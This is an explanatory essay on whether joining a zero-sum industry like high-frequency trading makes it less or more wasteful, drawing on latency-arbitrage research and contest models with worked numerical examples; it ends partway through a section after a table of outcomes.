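# Can joining a zero-sum industry make it less harmful?

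## The argument and the terms it uses

In some industries, firms compete mainly over who gets a sum of money and add little to its size. Such competition is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gains equal the other side's losses, before counting the cost of competing. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within thousandths or millionths of a second, is the standard example. Corporate law is another candidate. *Show me the harm* (2013), by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, points out that two sides in a lawsuit can keep adding lawyers and perhaps get the same result as if both had held back. One view holds that a less harmful person or firm should join such an industry and win, because this takes profit from worse rivals, cuts waste or puts the money to better use. The opposing view holds that every entrant intensifies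 the competition.

Suppose a trader at a bank thinks the race to trade a few microseconds sooner is useless, and a high-frequency firm offers her a job in it. She is good, so the firm will win more races if she joins. Its rivals will then earn less and perhaps shrink. She could also give away half her salary, which the next candidate probably would not. But the rivals may respond by hiring someone equally good, which would put two more clever people into work she thinks is useless.

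Real people have been in roughly her position. Jason Trigg worked for a high-frequency trading firm to give more to the Against Malaria Foundation, and Jeff Kaufman's *Arguing About Banking* (2013) collects some of the reactions. One commenter compared Trigg to a lumberjack who spends his wages on planting trees. Kaufman asks whether a person who takes such a job replaces someone who would have done much the same harm and done less good with the money. Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, wrote that after two years he felt like a leech, according to Finance Magnates' *What Would Bentham Make of High-Frequency Trading?* *Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading*, by the trading firm Headlands Tech, describes engineers at big firms who expect their work to protect an employer's lead for a year or two and then be worth nothing. The essay argues that they are wrong.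 A trading firm has an interest in that conclusion, though that does not make it false.

The case for joining seems to have no founding text. Economists, traders and writers in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers) have each supplied parts of it, most of them while answering other questions.

### One race over an out-of-date price

High-frequency trading has no agreed or legal definition (Congressional Research Service, *High Frequency Trading*, 2016), and the term covers several activities. The argument mostly concerns one of them, and a made-up example shows how it works.

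An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell at stated prices. The best price trades first, and among offers at the same price, the earliest trades first. Many offers come from *market makers*, traders who post one price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell. Take a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A market maker might offer to buy shares in the fund at $100.00 and to sell them at $100.02. The two-cent gap is the *spread*. If one investor sells to the market maker and another buys from it a moment later, the market maker keeps two cents a share, and both investors trade immediately.

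Now the price of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the same index, jumps in Chicago. The fund is suddenly worth about $100.10 a share, but the market maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares at $100.02 is still in the book. Two trading firms, call them Ash and Birch, send orders to buy, and the market maker sends a message to cancel. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If Ash's order arrives first, Ash pays $100.02 for shares worth $100.10 and makes $80, which the market maker loses. Birch gets nothing but has still paid for its equipment. If the cancellation arrives first, neither firm makes anything and the market maker avoids the loss, which is why market makers buy speed too.

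Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, which means profiting from an out-of-date price by trading at it before the firm that posted it can change it. Nobody in the example had secret information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the problem to the design of exchanges. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and owns the same machines, an exchange that handles messages one by one must process one firm's message first, and that firm gets the money. The market maker posts a wider spread to recover its losses. If it expects to lose $80 to latency arbitrage for every 20,000 shares it trades with ordinary investors, it needs an extra 0.4 cents a share from them to break even.

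Actual races are mostly for far less than $80, but they are frequent. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, studied nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from autumn 2015. They found about one race a minute for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2.

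Speed is an odd thing to invest in because a small lead decides who wins but has almost no effect on whether anyone does, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution argues. Steven Landsburg's *High Frequency Rentseeking* (2014) compares investing in speed with growing oranges. A new orange grower slightly lowers the value of existing groves, but customers gain what the other growers lose. A cable that is slightly faster than a rival's can take nearly all of the rival's value, with no matching gain to customers.

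### The terms

The $80 that Ash wins is the $80 that the market maker loses, so the trade is zero-sum. If Ash and Birch each spent $30 on equipment for that one race, the three firms together end up $60 poorer, and the race is *negative-sum*, meaning it leaves the participants and everyone else worse off in total. The distinction goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, by Glode and Ordoñez, builds on it with a model in which each firm divides its resources, such as staff, between creating value and taking value that a rival has created. The taking only moves money, but society loses what the staff who do it would otherwise have made.

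A *contest* is a competition in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning and do not get them back if they lose. A queue for a fixed number of concert tickets is a contest in which people spend hours, and Brian Mannix's *Races, Rushes, and Runs* (2013) treats queueing as related to what high-frequency traders do. The *prize* is what the contestants are trying to win, such as $10 million a year in profits from out-of-date quotes. *Effort* is what decides a contestant's chance of winning, here speed, and a unit of it can cost different contestants different amounts. Ash's engineers might save a microsecond for $1 million where Birch's need $3 million. *Waste* is the total cost of the resources the contestants use up, so if Ash spends $3 million and Birch $4 million on the $10 million prize, the waste is $7 million whoever wins. This spending is waste only to the extent that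 speed has no use outside the contest. Mala, in *High-Frequency Trading Is Good*, argues that speed does have such a use, because a market maker who can update prices quickly runs less risk and can afford a narrower spread.

Contestants reach an *equilibrium* when none of them would gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. Suppose Ash and Birch have equally fast links. If either firm switched to a slower link, it would lose more in races than it saved, and if it switched to a faster one, it would spend more than it gained. Both would be richer if they both switched to cheaper links, but neither will do it alone.

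*Free entry* means that competitors join until one more could not cover its costs. If each firm needs $2 million of equipment to compete for the $10 million, and all firms have equal chances, five firms break even on average and a sixth would lose money. The five firms together spend as much on equipment as the prize is worth. *Displacement* happens when a sixth firm (the *entrant*) joins anyway and one of the five *incumbents* closes because of it. Workers displace each other too, though usually not one for one. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* puts the number of jobs that one extra worker adds to a field between zero and one.

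### Three versions of the case for joining

People who say that joining can help may have quite different mechanisms in mind, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. In the *draining* version, the entrant does good by taking money away from rivals:

1. The prize is roughly fixed, so what the entrant wins, its rivals lose.
2. Rivals who lose profit cut back, leave or never start.
3. The harm that goes with them is greater than the harm the entrant brings.
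4. So the industry does less harm with the entrant in it.

*Compensating Financial Experts* gives some theoretical support to the idea that a good trader costs rivals money. In its model, traders earn more than the profits they bring in because of the losses they impose on other firms. An employer is in effect paying partly to keep them away from its competitors. The Week's *A healthy side effect of high-frequency trading?* suggests that fast traders may do some good by driving overconfident amateurs out of day trading. That would be an actual case of draining, though it may be only a hopeful guess.

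The argument is weakest where it assumes that lost profit leads to less activity. A firm that has already paid for its cable will keep using it as long as the winnings cover the running costs, and if it does close, another firm may take its place. *What happened when new competitors entered* covers whether incumbents reduced their activity in practice. *Whom a new worker displaces* covers whether a new employee pushes out another trader or adds to the number of traders.

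The *cheaper winning* version is about costs, and the entrant's motives do not matter to it:

1. The entrant can produce speed more cheaply than the incumbents can.
2. Incumbents who see little chance of beating the entrant spend less on trying.
3. Their spending falls by more than the entrant spends.
4. So the same prize goes to somebody at a lower total cost.

Say Ash and Birch each spend $4 million competing for the $10 million prize. Cedar then enters, spends $2 million and is so far ahead that both give up, so waste falls from $8 million to $2 million. But if Ash and Birch only cut their budgets to $3 million each, waste stays at $8 million despite Cedar's efficiency. *What one more contestant does to total spending* shows when each outcome occurs.

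Mala thinks races to be fastest limit themselves because they cost so much that few firms take part. Mala's example is Getco and other firms, which paid for fibre-optic lines between Chicago and New York from around 2007 and later scaled back. But they were discouraged only after they had spent the money. Headlands Tech says most of these firms did not foresee microwave links, which would leave the cables a few years to pay for themselves instead of 20. An entrant that scares rivals off saves something only if it does so before they build.

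In the *better winner* version, what counts is who ends up with the prize:

1. Somebody will win the prize whether or not the entrant joins.
2. The entrant wins some of it in place of others.
3. The entrant does less harm in winning it or with the proceeds, gives the money away, or uses the position to change the industry's rules.
4. That improvement is worth more than any extra harm or waste the entrant causes.
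5. So it is better that the entrant joins.

This version depends on *winner-dependent harm*, meaning harm to others that varies with who wins, or on an equivalent difference in the good the winner does. Most of its defenders write about careers. 80,000 Hours argued in 2013 that an ethical person in finance need only do less harm than their replacement would, which only requires being able to turn down some harmful opportunities. It also suggested pressing for reform from inside. A later 80,000 Hours post, *Is wealth inequality so extreme that it’s OK to be a ruthless trader?*, calls the race to trade milliseconds faster socially unproductive but defends joining it because the money mostly comes from very rich people and can go to very poor ones. The 80,000 Hours profile *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)* argues that if extra trading is like poker, we should discourage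 people who don't donate from entering, but those who give to effective charities still do good overall.

A trader who gives away a million dollars may well have done more good than harm, but the donations don't make the industry any less wasteful. A net benefit therefore wouldn't answer the trader at the bank if her worry is about the race itself. It also leaves open whether good done elsewhere can excuse harm done at work. 80,000 Hours' current review, *Earning to give in quantitative trading*, says that it cannot when the harm is significant. The review judges most of the work neutral and warns that some extremely high-frequency trading may have done damage. *When it matters who wins* covers the difference between one winner and another, and *Changing the rules from inside the industry* covers the hope of reform.

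### The case against joining

The opposing argument starts from the same fixed prize:

1. The entrant adds effort to the contest that would not otherwise have been there.
2. What counts is speed relative to others, so the entrant makes the rivals' existing speed worth less.
3. Rivals respond by spending more to catch up.
4. The extra effort does not enlarge the prize.
5. So total spending rises and the industry wastes more than before.

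The race may also raise costs for employers outside it. In Glode and Ordoñez's model, competition to take value from rivals can push up skilled workers' wages for all employers, including those who want to hire them for productive work.

Draining and cheaper winning conflict with this argument over whether rivals retreat or match, which is a factual question. The answer need not be the same in every industry, or for strong and weak entrants. The better winner version can hold even if rivals match, provided that the difference in who wins is worth more than the added waste. A single trader weighing that up can reasonably treat her own effect on the race as small, but a thousand people who reason as she does cannot treat their combined effect that way. *When every entrant makes the same argument* covers that case.

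Headlands Tech rejects the premise both sides share. It argues in its essay that markets have many niches, that a nanosecond's gain in one component never captures a whole market, and that the technology the firms build improves trading for everyone. If that is right, the trader at the bank was wrong about the race, and there is much less harm for her to reduce or add to. *How much of high-frequency trading is a zero-sum race* therefore comes next, and *When joining helps and when it feeds the race* combines the answers at the end.

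## How much of high-frequency trading is a zero-sum race

Whether Headlands Tech is right depends on what firms do with their speed. They can use it to keep their own quotes up to date, which may help the people who trade with them, or to trade against other firms' quotes before those firms update them. The same firm often does both with the same equipment, so its equipment purchases don't show how much of its business is zero-sum. Economists have tried to work out when speed is worth more to its owner than to everybody else, and more recently they have measured the races directly.

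### Why early information can pay more than it is worth

The theoretical argument goes back to a 1971 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer on the private and social value of information. In Uneasy Money's *The Real Problem with High-Frequency Trading*, Hirshleifer's former student David Glasner explains it with umbrellas. Someone in Dallas learns during a drought that it will rain tomorrow. If she buys 1,000 umbrellas today at $5 and sells them in the rain tomorrow at $15 (the numbers are invented), she makes $10,000. But the shops would have made that money if they had waited a day to sell, and Dallas has as many umbrellas as before. She would pay up to $10,000 for the forecast, even though it makes the city no richer.

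Glasner, who admits to knowing almost nothing about high-frequency trading, grants that society gains something when prices adjust sooner. If the woman's buying pushed up today's price, for instance, a wholesaler in Houston might send a truckload overnight and fewer people would get wet. He thinks such gains are small compared with the part of the trading that only moves money. The size of the gain must depend on whether anyone has time to act on the new price, and when it arrives only ten microseconds sooner, nobody can do anything with the extra time except trade.

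The economist Robin Hanson quantifies this in a post on Overcoming Bias. A trader with a piece of news earns the difference between the price now and the price once everyone knows, whether that takes five years or a millisecond. Society gains only from decisions people make while the price is more accurate than it would otherwise have been. Hanson therefore treats the social value of a trade as proportional to how long the trader has the news before everyone else. Her cost also grows with that time, because her money stays in the trade until the price catches up.

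Hanson compares trading on news that takes five years to come out with trading on news that the second-fastest firm will bring to the market between 20 nanoseconds and 500 microseconds later. Five years is roughly a trillion to a quadrillion times as long. If both trades earn the same, society gets that many times more from the five-year trade, but the trader must also leave her money in place that many times longer. Hanson multiplies the two factors and gets a distortion of between 10²⁴ and 10³⁰.

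Multiplying the two factors makes sense only if money tied up in trades is a trader's main cost. A high-frequency firm probably spends more on engineers, data and links. Dropping the assumption removes one factor and leaves a ratio between a trillion and a quadrillion. Hanson also assumes that fast and slow news move the price equally. In the average race that Aquilina and colleagues found in London, the winner earned about 0.017% of the value of the shares, whereas someone who works out that a company's shares will double earns 100%, about 6,000 times as much. Because Hanson counts only the value of accurate prices, the ratio also leaves out any improvement in spreads from fast trading.

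In the median London race, the winner beat the first loser by 46 microseconds. The winner therefore contributed to accurate prices by correcting one price about 46 microseconds sooner than somebody else would have.

Landsburg supports his comparison between oranges and cables with a calculation in *High Frequency Rentseeking*. Spread Networks had spent $300 million on a cable that saved traders three milliseconds. Landsburg assumes, very generously, that the whole economy stands still until a given trade goes through. A $15 trillion economy produces about $1,500 in three milliseconds, so he concludes that speeding up one trade could be worth at most that much. If only a millionth of the economy is waiting, the benefit is about an eighth of a cent.

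Several readers wanted to multiply the $1,500 by the billions of trades in a year. Landsburg replied that one would then have to multiply the private gain by the same number. He is right, but the average London race was worth only about £2 to its winner, far less than $1,500, so the upper bound doesn't show that traders gain more than society does. Only the estimate of an eighth of a cent shows that, and it comes from a guess about how much of the economy is waiting.

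Other readers said that nobody waits for a trade, and that speed matters because it lowers market makers' risk and so narrows their spreads. Landsburg answered that if all of history happened three milliseconds later, spreads would be the same. But a slow cable delays only the arrival of Chicago prices in New York, and in the meantime a New York market maker may be quoting the wrong price.

Landsburg's point about rival cables is harder to answer. The economist Don Boudreaux asked him whether Amazon was also wasteful, since it had ruined so many bookshops. Landsburg replied that some of that competition had brought customers huge improvements, and that no general theory separates wasteful scrambles for market position from useful ones, which means each case needs its own evidence.

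### The gap between Chicago and New York

Budish, Cramton and Shim studied one case closely, the trade between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the index fund in New York that Ash and Birch were racing for. They counted an opportunity whenever the two prices differed by more than the bid-ask spread, so that a trader could buy in one place and sell in the other at a profit. Cochrane (2014), an economist who reviewed the paper on his blog, points out that an opportunity could last 100 milliseconds in 2005 but within a few years seldom lasted more than 10. The profit on each one had not shrunk.

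This is odd, because competition normally reduces profit. If a baker is earning a lot, other bakers open shops and the price of bread falls. Here the firms were competing on speed, which affected how soon one of them collected the profit, but the size of the profit depended on how far the futures price had jumped. If a jump makes the fund worth eight cents more than the posted offer, the winner gets eight cents a share whether it arrives after 100 milliseconds or after five.

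The race therefore continues after each improvement in speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. When every firm needs 10 milliseconds, a firm that gets down to nine can win most of that money. Once they have all reached nine, a firm that gets down to eight can win most of the same $75 million, so the firm that reached nine first has to spend again to stay ahead. Firms stop when their signals travel at the speed of light, or when the next improvement would cost more than they expect to win before the others catch up.

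Mala thinks this estimate rests on a misreading of the price movements. In Mala's view, Budish and his co-authors write as if news about the index came from outside the markets and happened to reach Chicago first. But suppose a fund closes a large bet against the index by buying futures in Chicago. Its buying raises the futures price, and there is no other news. Nobody in New York could have known sooner, so some delay between the markets is unavoidable. The firm that sells futures to the fund and buys shares in New York is also useful, because it connects a buyer in Chicago with sellers in New York.

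Mala is probably right about many individual price moves. In London, about 14% of races began within 100 microseconds after a change in the best price in the order book, which suggests that orders set off some races without any outside news. But firms still race, because once the exchange publishes the new futures price, every firm with a fast link can see it, and the New York market maker's offer is out of date whatever caused the change. If the fastest firm did not connect the two markets, the next fastest would do so a moment later. Mala's objection has more force against the hope that a different trading schedule would close the gap altogether. *Changing the rules from inside the industry* discusses that hope.

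### Counting races in London

One pair of assets can't show how common races are across a market, and for a long time researchers couldn't count races because ordinary market data leave out the losers. If Ash buys the shares at the out-of-date price, the data show a purchase. Birch's order arrives a few microseconds later, when the shares are gone, and the order book doesn't record it.

Aquilina and colleagues got round this by using the messages between traders and the exchange. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain them from the London Stock Exchange. The 2.2 billion messages covered the shares of the country's 350 largest listed companies, including every failed order and every reply that a cancellation had come too late.

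To count as a race, an event had to involve at least two participants going for the same share at the same price, on the same side of the market and at the same time. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. "At the same time" was the hard part to define, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant.

The researchers solved this by working out whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest trading firms needed another 29 to respond. If the second message arrived within that combined time after the first, its sender could not have known the first one's result, and both were presumably responding to something earlier. The researchers never allowed a gap of more than 500 microseconds between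 the two messages.

Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for an average FTSE 100 share, and 22% of the trading by value took place in them. The typical race had about three participants. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the same six were the first loser in 85%. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Winning did not guarantee a profit, and about a fifth of races had lost the winner money based on the price a second later.

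Each race was small, but there were about 71,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms were competing for about £60 million a year in British shares and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. The worldwide figure assumes races take a similar proportion of trading in other countries. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly one defines a race, and it leaves out futures, government bonds, currencies and options.

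Most of this money comes from whoever posted the out-of-date quote. Firms that posted quotes lost about £183 per £1 million traded in races, and made about £23 per million outside them. To estimate how much this widens the spread, Aquilina and colleagues divide the race profits by all trading outside races and get about £53 per million. Since the spread cost investors a little over £300 per million, they conclude that trading would cost about 17% less without latency arbitrage.

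The 17% estimate depends on how close together participants must arrive to count as arriving at the same time. It falls to 7% if they must all arrive within 50 microseconds and rises to 42% if they can be three milliseconds apart. The wider window includes sophisticated firms that are slightly too slow, but it may also include some that were reacting to the first trade. The 17% estimate amounts to only about half a penny on a £100 trade. Aquilina and colleagues think households can ignore a charge of that size, though it is a considerable sum for large investors.

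In the London data, trading volume accounted for 81% of the day-to-day variation in race profits, and profits were higher on days when prices moved more. That's what one would expect if market activity sets the size of the prize and speed decides who gets it. Nine weeks is too short to show what happens as firms get faster, but the Chicago and New York prices cover several years and also suggest that speed doesn't change the size of the prize.

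### When firms buy too much speed

Firms could also be getting something useful for their money. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2011) presents a model in which speed has both a useful and a harmful effect. In the model, many institutions can each buy or sell one share of an asset. For reasons such as tax, some value it at a little more than it will pay out and others at a little less, so trades between them can benefit both sides. Before trading, each institution decides whether to pay a fixed cost to become fast.

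A fast institution is more likely to find someone to trade with, which benefits both sides. It also learns before slow institutions do whether the asset will pay out a high or a low amount, and it can trade on this at their expense. Slow institutions then tend to buy just before bad news and sell just before good news, which economists call *adverse selection*. Some slow institutions stop trading as a result, and the gains from their trades are lost.

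An institution deciding whether to become fast has no reason to count those losses. Suppose speed would bring it $5 million a year, with $3 million coming from trades that nobody would otherwise have made and $2 million coming at the expense of slow institutions. If speed costs $4 million a year, the institution will buy it, and the group as a whole will be $1 million worse off. Biais and colleagues show that firms generally invest more in speed than is best for them as a group. Investment can also spread, because under some conditions each new fast institution makes it more costly to remain slow. Institutions may then invest heavily only because they expect others to do the same.

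They stress that this is not an argument for a ban, because in many cases the best level of investment is above zero. The model doesn't show how far real firms' investment exceeds the best level. It also treats institutions as either fast or slow, so it doesn't capture the value of being slightly faster than another fast firm, which is what the London races were mostly about.

Glode and Ordoñez ask what happens as technology improves. One might hope that if better computers help market makers more than they help the firms that prey on them, the useful part of the industry will grow. In the model, firms do the opposite and move resources towards taking. Write π for the value a firm creates and α for the fraction of its rival's value that it takes. Firm i, with rival j, then earns

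πᵢ(1 − αⱼ) + πⱼαᵢ,

which is the part of its own value that it keeps plus the part of the rival's that it takes.

Suppose each firm creates $100 million and takes 10% of what the other creates. A new technology then doubles what both can create. An extra engineer who works on creating value now earns the firm twice as much, but so does one who works on taking it, because the rival has twice as much to take. The firms therefore have no reason to move staff from one job to the other. If the technology also makes taking slightly easier, an extra engineer is worth more in taking and less in creating, because the rival takes more of what the firm creates. Both firms then move staff towards taking, even if the technology helped creation far more.

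In the trading version of the model, firms create value by making markets for clients and take it by *electronic front-running*. A firm notices that part of a large investor's buy order has been filled on one exchange, reaches a second exchange before the rest of the order does, buys the shares there and sells them to the investor at a higher price. Market makers in the model may invest in speed purely to defend themselves. To the extent that their spending only offsets the front-runners' spending, society gains nothing from either.

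The result depends on a firm being able to take more when its rival creates more. Glode and Ordoñez point out that otherwise a technology that mainly helped creation could draw resources into creation. This seems a fair assumption for latency arbitrage, since race profits in London rose with trading volume. A shift towards taking also needn't mean that firms create less in total. In their numerical example, total value rises until the technology is very advanced, then falls.

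### What investors get from faster quotes

Mala explains why faster quotes should narrow spreads by comparing posting a price to selling an option. A market maker that offers shares at $100.02 in effect gives everyone a free option to buy at that price until it changes the offer. In standard theory, an option that expires sooner is worth less, so a market maker that can change its offers faster gives less away and can quote a narrower spread and offer more shares.

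The evidence on spreads is mostly favourable to high-frequency trading. Aquilina and colleagues, who are critical of latency arbitrage, agree that trading became clearly cheaper as markets went electronic. Mala cites a study of Canadian shares in which spreads fell by about 0.008% of the price when high-frequency firms arrived. *What happened when new competitors entered* examines this kind of evidence. Mala also relies on a report about Taiwan by Citadel, itself a large trading firm. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from matching orders in batches every five seconds to matching them continuously, spreads narrowed, the number of shares on offer more than doubled and volatility fell by 18%.

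Taiwan's experience suggests that continuous trading is better for investors than waiting five seconds, but it is weak evidence on whether saving the last few microseconds helps them. Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to the studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite. In 2005 a price gap between Chicago and New York could still last a tenth of a second. So investors probably had most of the benefit before firms were racing over microseconds, although other changes in the markets may have hidden some later gains.

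Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the profit per opportunity stayed about the same as delays shrank, which also counts against the comparison with options. That figure covers only gaps wide enough to trade on, so it could miss an improvement in smaller ones. If prices moved gradually, cutting a market maker's delay from 100 milliseconds to 10 would cut the value of the free option to about a third, because the value varies with the square root of time. A likely reason the profit held steady is that prices jump. When a price jumps, the market maker needs to cancel its offer before the fastest rival can buy, and making both of them ten times as fast doesn't improve its chances.

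Mala accepts that the benefit of greater speed must end at some point, and doubts that spreads would change if firms went from ten femtoseconds above the physical limit to five. But Mala thinks the benefit continues below a microsecond, because prices move in bursts even at that scale. The two sides differ mainly on this point, and neither has measured it directly. Mala also mentions chips and networks that other industries can use, but doesn't estimate their value.

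The way the fastest firms in London used their speed supports the critics. Firms won about 90% of races with orders to trade and only 10% with cancellations. The top six firms did about 80% of the trading against out-of-date quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes. Even these firms tried to cancel in only about 35% of the races in which their own quotes were at risk, and when they lost, they lost nearly as much per pound traded as slower firms. Outside races, however, the top six earned about £35 per £1 million on their quotes, compared with £15 for everyone else, so speed may also help market makers in ways that the race data don't capture.

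### What share of the business is a race

Market making by itself isn't zero-sum, since the investors on both sides gain from not having to wait for each other. When market makers compete by narrowing their spreads, investors keep the difference. Much of the trading by small American investors goes through market makers. Felix Salmon, in a review that Uneasy Money quotes, explains that their orders almost always go to a high-frequency firm, which fills them at the best price in the market and earns the spread.

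Latency arbitrage after a public price change is as close to zero-sum as trading gets, because a slightly slower firm would have made the same trade almost immediately. But the same microwave link can serve both latency arbitrage and a firm's other trading, so nobody can divide the firm's spending neatly between them.

Mala quotes an estimate by Headlands Tech that high-frequency firms take in less than $30 billion in revenue in most years. The $5 billion at stake in races would be roughly a sixth of that, and the range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion would be 8% to 28%. These percentages are more likely too low than too high, because the $30 billion is an upper figure and covers all assets, while the $5 billion covers only shares. The count of races also misses any front-running that only one firm attempted, because a race requires at least one other firm to lose. However, slower firms win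 some of the race money, and the $5 billion is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London in 2015.

The race may take a larger share of the firms' effort than of their revenue. A market maker with slightly worse forecasts than its rivals still does some business, but a firm that is slightly too slow wins almost no races, so firms have reason to spend heavily on small gains in speed. The trader at the bank is right that she'd be joining a race over a fixed prize if the high-frequency firm wants her to take microseconds off the link to Chicago, but most of her objections to the industry wouldn't apply if her job were to work out what price to quote.

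## What one more contestant does to total spending

Suppose the high-frequency firm does want the trader to take microseconds off the link to Chicago. If she succeeds, its rivals may spend more to catch up, or they may spend less because they decide they can't. Economists' models of contests predict which will happen. Most describe a new firm entering, but they also apply to an employee who makes an existing firm better.

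### Effort as lottery tickets

In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, effort works like lottery tickets. If Ash has three tickets and Birch has two, Ash wins 60% of the time. This could describe firms whose speeds vary a little from race to race, so that the faster one usually wins.

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives the equilibrium for contestants with different costs. Let the prize be worth 1. Contestant i chooses effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and X is everybody's effort added together. The contestant's expected profit is its chance of winning minus what it spends:

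xᵢ/X − cᵢxᵢ.

A little more effort raises the chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X² per unit. It pays to add effort until this gain equals the cost:

(X − xᵢ)/X² = cᵢ.

Each of the n contestants who make any effort has an equation like this. Adding them up gives (n − 1)/X on the left and the sum of the costs on the right, so

X = (n − 1)/Σcᵢ.

The same equations imply that contestant i wins with probability 1 − cᵢX, and that its expected profit is the square of that probability. A contestant stays out if its costs are so high that cᵢX would be 1 or more.

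The examples below apply these formulas to invented numbers and don't come from any paper.

### An entrant as good as the incumbents

Suppose Ash and Birch each have a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Each firm spends 0.25, wins half the time and makes a profit of 0.25, so total effort is 0.50 and half the prize is wasted. If Cedar joins with the same costs, each of the three firms spends 0.22, wins a third of the time and makes a profit of 0.11. Waste rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the joint profit of Ash and Birch falls from 0.50 to 0.22.

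Cedar's entry has therefore reduced its rivals' profits and increased total spending. Ash and Birch lost 0.28 between them, of which Cedar kept 0.11 as profit and 0.17 went on extra effort. So 60% of what they lost benefited nobody. With more incumbents, this share falls towards a half but never below it.

Ash and Birch retreated a little, but their combined spending fell by only 0.06, much less than the 0.22 Cedar spent. Whether a firm retreats depends on how strong its rivals already are. If a firm has a cost of 1 and its rivals' total effort is Y, its best effort is √Y − Y, a formula Corchón uses to show that firms don't always respond to rivals in the same direction. The best effort is 0.22 when rivals put in 0.1, rises to 0.25 when they put in 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when they put in 0.81. A firm that is comfortably ahead therefore spends more when its rivals do, while a firm that is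 behind spends less.

With n equal firms, waste is (n − 1)/n, so each new entrant adds less waste than the one before. A fourth firm raises waste from 0.67 to 0.75, but a tenth raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90.

### When lost profit holds rivals back

The draining version of the argument works only if lost profit makes Ash and Birch do less in later years, and nothing in the formulas implies that it does. If next year's prize is still worth 1 and Ash's costs haven't changed, Ash can expect to make money from an effort of 0.22, whether last year was good or bad. If it is short of cash, it can borrow or sell shares, because investors can expect a return too.

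Lost profit would reduce the incumbents' spending in later rounds only if they relied on profits kept from previous years and couldn't raise outside money. That may be true of some small trading firms, for instance if they can't show investors how they make money without giving away their methods.

Even then, the effect may not last. Suppose the losses force Ash and Birch to cut their effort to 0.1 each. Cedar's best response is about 0.25, so waste falls to 0.45, lower than before Cedar arrived. But Ash and Birch still win about 0.22 each on average, just enough to pay for a full effort the following year. Their effort stays low only if something else uses up their winnings.

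Bad luck could ruin a firm in a contest for one large prize a year, because after three losses in a row it may have nothing left. This is less plausible in latency arbitrage, where London alone had about 71,000 races a day and luck largely averages out. Fixed costs are more likely to ruin a firm there.

### Fixed costs and firms that leave

Suppose each firm must pay 0.1 a year for equipment before it can make any effort. Three equal firms would each make 0.11 before this cost and 0.01 after it. Four would each make 0.0625 before the cost and lose 0.0375 after it. With free entry, three firms will therefore compete.

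A fourth firm, Elm, joins anyway and commits to staying. All four lose money until one of the others gives up. With three firms left, waste returns to its old level of 0.97 (0.67 in effort and 0.30 in fixed costs). Elm has replaced another firm without changing the size of the race. That may still be worthwhile if Elm does less harm with its winnings, which *When it matters who wins* discusses.

The adjustment may take years. An incumbent that can't resell its cable makes 0.0625 a year by staying and nothing by leaving, so it will stay until the cable needs replacing. Until then, the four firms together spend 0.08 a year more on effort than three would, and Elm's equipment costs another 0.10 a year. If the first incumbent leaves after three years, the displacement will have cost about 0.55, more than half of a year's prize.

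Elm could avoid most of this cost by entering before the third incumbent had built anything. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, model potential contestants who decide in turn whether to enter. If the firms are equally good, the early ones fill the available places and the later ones stay out. A late entrant must therefore be better than the incumbents or willing to lose money until one of them leaves.

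*Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* shows that when demand falls in an ordinary market, too few firms may leave, even if they can recover some of their fixed costs, for example by selling equipment. A firm that stays takes sales from its rivals and has no reason to count their loss. A trading firm likewise has no reason to count the races its rivals lose to it.

A race with few competitors can still be wasteful, because the high cost of entry that Mala expects to limit the race is itself part of the waste. In the lottery model, four equal firms spend 75% of the prize on effort. Cornes and Hartley point out that if a fifth firm chose not to join them, entry must cost more than the 4% of the prize it would have earned. The four that did enter must each have paid that much, so total waste is at least 91%. If entry costs almost a quarter of the prize, only two firms will compete, and nearly the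 whole prize will still go to waste. We therefore can't infer much about how much the race costs from the fact that six firms won 82% of the London races.

### An entrant with lower costs

So far the entrant has been no more efficient than the incumbents. Suppose instead that Cedar's cost of producing speed is 0.2, while Ash and Birch still have a cost of 1. Total effort is 2/2.2, or 0.91. Cedar wins 82% of the time and spends 0.15. Ash and Birch win 9% each and together spend 0.17, down from 0.50 before Cedar entered, so total waste falls to 0.31.

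The table shows what happens at other costs.

| Cedar's cost per unit | Total effort | Waste | Cedar's chance of winning | Joint profit of Ash and Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar stays out | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 14% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 43% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 60% | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 82% | 0.02 |

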